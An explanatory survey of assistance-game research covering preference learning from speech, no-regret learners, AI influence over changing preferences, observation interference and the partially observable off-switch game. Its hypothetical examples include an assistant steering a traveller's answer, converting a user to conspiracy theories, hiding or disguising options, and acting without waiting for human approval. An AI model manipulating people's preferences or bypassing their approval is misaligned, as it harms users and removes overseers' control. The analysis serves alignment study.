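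When an assistant learns from speech, the assumption is therefore part of the speaker model, which has to include something like "people usually mean what they say about their wishes". This still helps, because one short assumption that most people share can settle many questions that behaviour leaves open.

How much an assistant learns from a remark depends on its model of the speaker. For example, a traveller who always books at the last minute may enjoy spontaneity or may keep putting off the booking. Suppose the two are equally likely, and the traveller says "I hate leaving this so late". If 40% of procrastinators would say this and only 5% of spontaneous people would, the probability of procrastination rises to 89%. If both would say it equally often, perhaps to apologise to whoever is helping them, the probability stays at 50%.

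People's accounts of their own errors are also unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people overlooked their own biases and described their values differently depending on the order of the questions. An assistant that asks "Was that a mistake?" may get an answer that depends on how it asked.

Assumptions can also come from a theory of why people make mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests treating people as *resource-rational*, meaning that they make good use of limited time and attention. An assistant that did this would be more inclined to think that someone overlooked a flight because there were forty on the screen than that they were trying to get the worst one. It would also give more weight to decisions people thought about for longer.

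Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this may avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas but thought them extremely hard to put into practice. Resource rationality is itself a normative assumption, because no amount of behaviour could prove it, but it is a far more detailed and plausible one than simplicity.

### People who are still finding out what they want

Even an honest speaker can be wrong about their own tastes. Someone who has seen one bad thriller may say they don't like thrillers, then later discover that they do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can learn about such a person, who has a fixed reward function but has to discover it by trying things. The observer sees each choice but never the reward.

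Their weaker assumption is that the person is a *no-regret* learner, meaning the person's average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do almost as well as the person by predicting that the person's last choice was their favourite. With rewards between 0 and 1, if the person's total loss over $T$ choices is at most $f(T)$, the observer's is at most $1 + f(T)$. In a problem with several situations, the observer remembers the last choice in each, and the 1 becomes the number of situations.

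The observer isn't guaranteed to learn anything else. A viewer who watches only thrillers might love them and get nothing from other films, or might like all films equally. Both viewers have no regret and make identical choices, so any estimate of how much they value comedies must be wrong for at least one of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the total error can therefore keep growing in proportion to $T$. This error matters when no thriller is available, because the best choice then depends on how much the viewer values other films.

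The stronger assumption is that the person chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, using reward estimates that improve over time. The assistant can then infer how much worse the worse options are from how often the person picks them. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and a viewer eventually chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. Thrillers are worth $\log(60/30) \approx 0.69$ more than comedies, which are worth $\log(30/10) \approx 1.10$ more than documentaries.

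The observer applies this calculation to all the choices so far, including the early mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the total error in the person's own estimates grows as $\sqrt{T}$, so does the observer's, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average error then shrinks towards zero. The method identifies only the differences between rewards, and the bound becomes much weaker if the person rarely picks some of the options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture bounds without this weakness for predicting the person's best option and choice probabilities, but have not proved them.

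These results cover only behaviour, but they suggest that speech could help. If one of the two thriller fans said "I'd be just as happy with a comedy", the assistant could tell them apart immediately, provided it could trust the remark. But a person who is still learning what they like can report only their current estimate. An assistant would misread the speaker if it gave a remark from the first week the same weight as one from the fiftieth, even if both were sincere.

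### Changing what people say

An assistant's words can affect the evidence it receives. Suppose a traveller wants nonstop flights, which are available for half of their trips. A nonstop flight is worth 10 to them and a connecting flight 2, so an assistant that books a nonstop whenever it can will average 6 per trip.

Now suppose the developer scores the assistant's bookings using its final estimate of what the traveller wants. Before the first booking, the assistant remarks that most people are happy with a connection, and the traveller politely agrees. In the final estimate, a connection is worth 9 to the traveller, and connections are always available. The assistant's score rises from 6 to 9 per trip, but each trip is worth only 2 to the traveller, who still prefers nonstop flights.

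An assistant with an accurate speaker model would realise that most people agree with such a remark whatever they want. For any question or remark $q$ and possible replies $y$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\sum_y P(y \mid q)\,P(\theta \mid y, q) = P(\theta)$$

On average, the assistant's belief about the traveller's goal after a reply equals its belief before it. The assistant can therefore expect to learn from a good question, but not to shift its belief in a direction it has chosen. If the true goal is fixed and determines the reward, the assistant gains nothing by steering the traveller's answer. It has an incentive to do so when its model of the speaker leaves out its own influence, or when its score depends directly on what people say.

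The incentive also appears when the assistant actually leads the traveller to prefer connections. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the reward parameter change at each step, partly in response to what the assistant does. It is then hard to decide whether the traveller's earlier or later preferences should count.

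In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first showing, which gives a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later showing at 100. If the system adds up Bob's reward as he feels it at the time, the total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later changed his mind, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them.

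#### Which version of the person should count?

Developers could train the system on the preferences that people start with, which removes the reason to convert Bob to conspiracy theories. But if he already believes in them, the system will keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Their example is a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging unhealthy thoughts because the user endorsed them when the developers measured his preferences.

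Using people's final preferences has the opposite problem. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for fast food. An assistant that maximises her final satisfaction may find it easier to soothe her worries about health than to change her diet. Alice would then be truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

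The system could also plan only a short way ahead. If it considered just the next step, it would leave Bob alone, because it would count only the −100. Carroll and colleagues find that a short horizon helps in some cases but can create other incentives to influence people.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives, including a new one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each either leads to undesirable influence or is so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only optimal choice. Carroll et al. remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory that covers every case.

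Armstrong and Mindermann suggest treating manipulation as an error in the planner instead of a change in the reward. On this account, an assistant overrides a person's preferences when it puts them in a situation where they act badly by the standards of their original reward function. This would let an assistant distinguish an informative advertisement from a manipulative one, but only if it already knows the original reward function.

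Uncertainty about which preferences count can restore the incentive to manipulate. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that a person's original preferences are what count, and gives a 5% chance to the preferences the person would have after manipulation. Without manipulation, the result is worth 6 by either set of preferences. With it, the result is worth 5.9 by the original preferences and 10 by the new ones. The expected value of manipulating is then 0.95 × 5.9 + 0.05 × 10 = 6.1, which is higher than 6, so the assistant does better by its own estimate if it manipulates the person. The assistant can also choose which new preferences to create, so it can look for ones that are easy to satisfy.

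### Are preferences the right target?

These problems have led some researchers to question whether an assistant should aim to satisfy preferences at all. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through interaction with AI systems. Measuring how well a system satisfies the preferences people express therefore can't show whether it respects their agency or gets their agreement by shaping what they want.

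Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic facts about a person. A preference only ranks one option above another. Without knowing why a traveller prefers the Friday flight, an assistant can't reliably predict what they would want next month. If the reason was a daughter's birthday, the traveller will no longer prefer Fridays but will still want to arrive in time for family occasions.

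They also argue that people can't always rank their options. Their example is someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither and yet not be indifferent. An indifferent person would choose whichever country offered a slightly higher salary, but this person might not. A reward function can't represent this because it gives each option a single number, so either one option scores higher or the two are tied.

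Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align an assistant with standards for a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Such standards might forbid the remark about connections even if it made travellers happier. They could also require an assistant to lay out a hard choice instead of making it. The researchers still accept learned reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another, which probably include booking an ordinary flight.

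Someone who builds assistance games can accept much of this criticism and still defend the method. The reward parameter could describe what a person values and why, instead of listing weights on price and carrier, and the state could record promises and other relevant history. This would answer the complaint that preferences leave out reasons, although a single number would still hide the fact that people can't rank some choices.

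A good assistant also has to know what the person is trying to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe judging whether an action is helpful as estimating the other person's goal and then asking whether the action served it. Changing the assistant's target makes that estimate one consideration among several instead of the quantity to maximise, but the assistant still needs a speaker model, and that model can still be wrong.

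The negotiated standards have a similar weakness, because people would have to say what a good assistant should do, and their answers would also depend on how someone asked and perhaps on expectations shaped by years of using assistants. But a public rule against leading questions is easier to inspect and contest than one traveller's estimated weights, and it doesn't change when that traveller politely agrees that a connection would be fine.

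## What changes when the assistant knows things the human does not?

In most of the games so far, the only private information was the goal, which the human knew. A real booking assistant knows things the traveller doesn't, such as which connections people tend to miss. Each side then has something to tell the other, and the assistant partly controls what the traveller sees.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study this situation. A *partially observable assistance game* keeps the states, actions, shared reward and hidden parameter $\theta$ of the original game, and adds three components:

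- $\Omega^H$, the observations that the human can receive.
- $\Omega^A$, the observations that the assistant can receive.
- $O(o^H, o^A \mid s', a^H, a^A)$, the probability that the players receive observations $o^H$ and $o^A$ after their actions lead to state $s'$.

Each player's policy can now depend only on that player's own observations and past actions. Because $O$ depends on $a^A$, the assistant can change what the human sees, for example by leaving flights off a list.

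### When hiding something helps

An assistant's action *interferes with observations* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human strictly more information. One observation is at least as informative as another if someone who had the first could produce the second by dropping details or adding random noise, without knowing the true state.

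Emmons and colleagues distinguish interference from deception. Under interference, a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about the world, though less certain ones.

In one of their examples, a human wants to install CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics chips. Ten versions are available, and the human asks the computer to list them. Only the assistant knows which are compatible with the machine's other software. The assistant can remove any versions from the list before the human sees it. The human then installs one, and the pair earns 1 if it is compatible and 0 otherwise.

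Suppose five versions are available and two are compatible. With the full list, the human has to guess and earns 0.4 on average. If the assistant removes the three incompatible versions, the human can install either of the remaining two and earn 1. The assistant's best policy is therefore to hide part of the list, even though it has the same goal as the human. The human doesn't need a code to interpret the shortened list, and can read it as if nobody had touched it.

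#### Why more information still can't hurt

This seems to contradict the earlier result that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by comparing whole policies instead of single actions.

If the human knows only that the assistant removed some versions, perhaps at random, a short list is less informative than a full one. But if the human knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they can tell that every version on the short list works, which they couldn't learn from the full list. The human no longer learns which incompatible versions were available, but has no use for that fact.

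Emmons and colleagues prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, doesn't interfere with what the human observes. If an optimal policy gave the human less information than another policy with the same effect on the world, the assistant could switch to the more informative policy, and the human could ignore the extra information and act as before. The pair would get the same reward, so the old argument about ignoring information still works with two players.

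An assistant also doesn't need interfering actions if it has no private information, or if it can freely send the human messages detailed enough to convey everything it has observed. In the example, it could just name a version that works. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

Hiding things can also destroy useful information. Emmons and colleagues study this with a list of products, each worth the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number and the assistant sees the second. Suppose there are three products, all the numbers are random, and the human always picks the visible product with the highest first number. If the assistant hides nothing, the average reward is 1.25. Hiding the product with the lowest second number raises it to 1.29. Hiding the two lowest brings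 it back to 1.25, because the assistant then makes the choice alone, without using what the human knows. In their experiments, an assistant with more private information had a stronger incentive to hide products.

### Learning a preference by disguising the options

An assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. In another of the paper's examples, a human chooses between two machines in a computing cluster. The human cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether its processor comes from AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference and must later choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for the human.

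Today both machines are CPU machines, one from each manufacturer. If the assistant shows them as they are, the human picks the preferred manufacturer and the assistant learns nothing about the human's preference regarding GPUs. If it makes one of them look like a GPU machine, the human's choice reveals that preference, which matters later.

Suppose the right type of machine is worth 10 later, the preferred manufacturer is worth 1 today, and all preferences are equally likely. (The numbers are made up.)

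| What happens today | Reward today | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sees the true options and picks the favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Assistant disguises one machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Human sees the true options but uses the choice as a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Human picks the favourite and also states a preference about GPUs | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In the third row, picking the first machine means "I like GPUs" and picking the second means "I like CPUs". This code works as well as the disguise, but Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible, because the human and the assistant would have to agree in advance to let it override what the human wants today. If the human instead picks the better of the visible options, the best assistant has to interfere, and this time it still counts as interference when we compare whole policies.

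Once the human can state their preferences, the assistant no longer has an incentive to interfere with what the human observes in order to learn them. In the flight game, an assistant that can't receive messages might display a sold-out flight to see whether the traveller would pick it. It has no need to do this if the traveller can say "I'd pay more for a nonstop." Emmons and colleagues prove that if both players can send free and sufficiently detailed messages, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the human takes observations at face value and picks the option that looks best right now, while the assistant never interferes. The theorem needs messages in both directions, because if only the human could send them, the assistant would still have a reason to hide incompatible software.

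### Simplifying a choice for someone who makes mistakes

Even when a human can communicate their preferences, the assistant can still have an incentive to withhold information. Suppose a human must run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which reveals which setting is better and by how much, or a summary, which reveals only which is better. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average.

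If the human chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, the average rewards are:

| How reliably the human chooses | Summary | Full manual |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 4.00 | 3.94 |

Emmons and colleagues use $\beta = 1$, where the summary is slightly better. The human makes more mistakes with the manual because they sometimes learn from it that the choice hardly matters. Emmons and colleagues instead say that a long manual is easier to misread, but length plays no part in the calculation. For a less reliable human, the manual is better because the benefit of knowing when the stakes are high outweighs the effect of these extra mistakes.

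They also prove that for every value of $\beta$ there is some game in which the assistant should interfere, even though neither player has private information. Whether it should simplify a particular choice depends on the stakes and on how the person makes mistakes.

### Should the assistant wait for approval?

Private information also affects when the assistant should let the human decide. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or wait. If it waits, the human can approve the action or switch the assistant off. In an earlier version of the game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) assumed that the human knew everything the assistant knew. Under that assumption, an assistant with a rational human partner had no reason to avoid being switched off.

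In the new version, each player sees only part of the situation. For example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoffs for running the code are below, and the payoff for not running it is 0.

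| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a human with version 1.0 should refuse, since approving would be worth −1 on average. A human with version 2.0 should approve, since approving would be worth 2 on average. The average payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

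The pair does better if the assistant runs the old code without asking and waits only when it has the new code. The human can then infer from the wait that the code is new, and approves it only on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. The assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

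#### When each side can send a message

Garber and colleagues then add a round of cheap talk. After seeing their observations, each player simultaneously sends one message from a fixed set, and the game continues as before.

If the assistant has at least as many messages as there are observations it could make, it can tell the human everything it has seen, and there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always waits. If the human has at least as many messages as there are observations they could make, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never waits. In the file example, two messages are enough for either player. The code then runs only where it works, for an average payoff of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2.

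A larger set of messages cannot lower the best possible payoff, because the players can leave the new messages unused. But a larger set can change how often the assistant waits. Garber and colleagues give an example in which the assistant has three possible observations and the human has four. Suppose, for instance, that the assistant sees which of three programs it has, the human knows which of four computers the program would run on, and all combinations are equally likely.

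| Computer | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +15 | −30 | −3 |
| 2 | −30 | +15 | −3 |
| 3 | −30 | −30 | +3 |
| 4 | +30 | +30 | +30 |

Without messages, the assistant should always wait. The human doesn't know which program the assistant has, so they approve only on computer 4, and the average payoff is 90 / 12 = 7.5. Running program C without asking would lower the average to 7.25.

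Now suppose the assistant can send one of two messages, "A" or "B". If it has program A or B, it can say which one and wait, and if it has program C, it can run it without asking. The human approves program A on computers 1 and 4, and program B on computers 2 and 4. The average payoff rises to 117 / 12 = 9.75, and the assistant waits two-thirds of the time instead of every time.

Garber and colleagues conclude that this is the best the pair can do, but they overlook a tie. The assistant could always wait and use one message for A and the other for "B or C". The human would approve on computers 1 and 4 after the first message and on computers 2 and 4 after the second, which also earns 9.75. Their conclusion holds without a tie if program C is worth 4.5 instead of 3 on computer 3, because waiting less often then earns 9.88 and always waiting earns 9.75. Without messages, always waiting is still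 best.

With two messages, the assistant can distinguish A from B, which prevents the worst mistakes, but it has none left for C. Acting on C without asking avoids confusing it with A or B. With a third message, the assistant can name every program and always wait, for an average payoff of 10.25 in the original example.

The fall in waiting can be much larger. In the general version of the example, A and B each have probability $p$, and the payoffs change so that the averages stay the same. If $p$ is 1%, getting a second message takes an assistant that follows the first plan from always waiting to waiting 2% of the time.

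What the human can see and say also affects how often the assistant waits. In a variant of the file example, the assistant always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When the human sees the full number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant now runs one kind of code without asking. In a different game, giving the human a choice of two messages raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.3 and makes the assistant wait more often.

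These results assume that the human understands what the assistant's waiting implies. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores that implication and decides only from their own observation. Giving this human better information can lower the average payoff. In one example, it falls from 1/2 to 1/3 because the human starts to reject an action that the assistant would have proposed only when it was safe.

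Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that waits less can be a concern even when the human's payoff is higher, because the payoff in a model may leave out some of what the person wants. An assistant that maximises such a payoff could bypass the human in exactly the cases where the human would have noticed the omission. Their model also has only one round, a rational human and no penalty for asking, so developers can't use it to work out how often a real assistant should wait.

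### How few bits are enough?

Telling the other side everything solves these problems, but people rarely have time for it. Choosing what to leave out is hard even for a computer. Garber and colleagues prove that, in their one-round game without messages, deciding whether any pair of policies reaches a given payoff is NP-complete.

Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ask when a program can quickly find a conversation that is both short and useful, in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*. In their model, two parties each receive a private observation and exchange bits. A third party, who has heard only the conversation, then chooses an action, and all three get the same reward. The human is one of the first two parties, and the human's observation can include the goal. If one of these two informed parties acts instead of the third, the shortest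 conversation gets shorter by at most the number of bits needed to name an action.

The *communication complexity* of the game $G$ for a target reward $\alpha$ is the fewest bits that any protocol needs to reach that reward on average:

$$CC_\alpha(G) = \min_{\pi:\ \text{reward}(\pi) \ge \alpha} \text{length}(\pi)$$

Here the length of a protocol $\pi$ is the number of bits in its longest possible conversation. The definition does not account for how long it would take to find the protocol.

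Suppose a traveller has a date in their calendar and an assistant has one in the airline's records. The dates are either the same or one day apart, and the traveller and assistant need to find out which. Reading out the traveller's date takes 9 bits for a year of 365 days, and the assistant's reply takes one more. If each instead says whether their day of the year is an odd or even number, they need only 2 bits in total.

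Finding such a trick by brute force is hopeless, because even a single bit from the traveller could divide the 365 dates into two groups in $2^{365}$ ways.

#### Sorting observations into groups

The algorithm of Bedaywi and colleagues builds a simplified version of the game. It chooses groups of possible observations for the human and for the assistant. Each of them reports which of their own groups contain what they observed. The third party then picks the action with the highest average reward given those reports.

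Groups can overlap, and the algorithm chooses them so that the simplified game closely resembles the original. Let $r$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the reward in the simplified game, where each combination of reports gets the average reward of all the observations that would produce it. For every action $a$, every set $S$ of human observations and every set $T$ of assistant observations, the algorithm ensures that

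$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(o^H \in S,\ o^A \in T)\,\big(r(a) - \hat r(a)\big)\big]\Big| \le \epsilon$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if both observations are in their sets and 0 otherwise. This takes a number of groups proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, however many observations are possible.

The condition is useful because each bit in a conversation only narrows down what one of the parties might have seen. A conversation of $k$ bits therefore divides the possibilities into at most $2^k$ combinations of a set $S$ and a set $T$, with one action for each. Using the best short protocol in the simplified game loses at most $\epsilon$ on each combination, so it loses at most $2^k \epsilon$ in total. Reporting every group does at least as well as that protocol in the simplified game, and it earns exactly the same average reward in the original game as in the simplified one, because the simplified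 rewards are true averages.

To get within $\delta$ of the target reward, the protocol needs a number of bits of order

$$\frac{2^{CC_\alpha(G)}\,\min\{m,\ 2^{CC_\alpha(G)}\}}{\delta^2}$$

where $m$ is the number of actions. The running time is polynomial in the numbers of observations and actions and in $1/\delta$. The program doesn't need to know the communication complexity, since it can start with a few groups and add more until the reward is high enough.

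The bound doesn't grow with the number of observations, but it can still be very large. For the two dates, with $\delta = 0.1$ and a hidden constant of 1, it is $4 \times 2 / 0.01 = 800$ bits. Both parties could report everything they observed in fewer bits, unless each had more than $2^{400}$ possible observations. No computer could run the algorithm in that case, because its running time grows with the number of possible observations. In practice the algorithm might find a much shorter protocol, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

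A person would also have trouble taking part, because the groups don't have to correspond to any named idea and the human might have to answer hundreds of yes-or-no questions about them. The method seems better suited to two programs, or to an AI agent deciding which notes to keep for later, one of the applications Bedaywi and colleagues have in mind.

#### Why a fast algorithm may need a long conversation

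Bedaywi and colleagues also prove that the exponential growth is unavoidable for perfect rewards, unless P = NP. Their proof uses *graph colouring*, the problem of colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour.

Each party sees one point in a network. The two points are either the same or connected, and the parties have to work out which. If they share a colouring of the network, in which connected points always have different colours, one party can name the colour of its point and the other can reply whether its own point has that colour. With $q$ colours, this takes $1 + \lceil \log_2 q \rceil$ bits. The two dates are a simple case, in which the network is a line of days and the colours are odd and even.

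A short protocol also gives a colouring, in which each point's colour is the conversation that occurs when both parties see that point. If two different points have the same colour, the same conversation also occurs when one party sees the first point and the other sees the second. If those points were connected, the protocol would give the same answer for "same" and "connected", and would sometimes be wrong. A perfect protocol with $\ell$ bits therefore gives connected points different colours, using at most $2^\ell$ colours.

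It is NP-hard to colour a network quickly with few colours, even when a colouring with far fewer exists. The known result, for $q$ of at least 4, is that a fast algorithm can't always get below $\binom{q}{\lfloor q/2 \rfloor}$ colours. This gives the following limits:

| Colours needed | Bits that are enough | Bits a fast algorithm may need |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 5 | 14 |
| 64 | 7 | 61 |

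The proof applies only to perfect rewards, so it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that finds short protocols with slightly lower rewards. It also relies on the two observations being related, since the points are always the same or connected. Bedaywi and colleagues suspect that a similar result for independent observations would be extremely difficult to prove when only one action is correct.

### Agreeing too soon

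People often share information more simply. Each says what they would do, listens to the other, and reconsiders. This resembles a procedure based on work by the economist Robert Aumann, who showed in 1976 that two people with the same starting beliefs can't knowingly disagree. Bedaywi and colleagues study a version in which the two parties keep announcing the action each thinks is best, given everything they have heard.

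Immediate agreement can be almost worthless. Suppose a human and an assistant each know one random digit, and they have to name the last digit of the sum. A correct answer earns 0.99, except that a correct answer of 0 earns 1. Knowing one digit gives no information about the last digit of the sum, so both think 0 is slightly better than any other answer. Both announce 0 whatever their digits are, so neither learns anything from the other's announcement and neither changes their answer. They earn 0.1 on average, but they would have averaged 0.991 if they had told each other their digits.

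Bedaywi and colleagues call this *lasting agreement*. The parties agree on an action, and neither could have an observation that would lead them to prefer a different action. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that when rewards can't be negative, lasting agreement between two parties earns at least $\alpha / 2^{CC_\alpha(G)/2}$. For example, if 2 bits are enough for a perfect reward, lasting agreement earns at least half of it. The digit game comes close to this lower bound.

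In the calendar example, lasting agreement leads to the right answer but takes a long time. Suppose each pair of matching dates is 1.5 times as likely as each pair of neighbouring dates. A traveller whose date is in the middle of the year puts the probability of a match at 1.5 / 3.5, or 43%, and so announces a mismatch. The probability rises to 60% only if the traveller's date is the first or last day of the year, which has one neighbour instead of two.

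The parties therefore usually agree on a mismatch in the first round, and would be wrong about 43% of the time if they stopped there. If they continue, they learn from each round only that neither date is at the edge of the remaining range, which removes one day from each end. On average they need about 90 rounds, or 180 bits, to settle the question. They could have settled it with 2 bits if each had said whether their date was odd or even.

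Earlier researchers found conditions under which agreement does work. One, called *weak learnability*, requires that whenever the best fixed action is far from perfect, at least one party can improve on it by some minimum amount using only its own observation. Each announcement then adds something useful until the reward is high. Bedaywi and colleagues show that games with this property and a fixed number of actions also have a communication complexity that doesn't grow with the number of observations, so their algorithm covers those games too. The digit game doesn't satisfy weak learnability at the start, because neither digit alone helps a party improve on 0.
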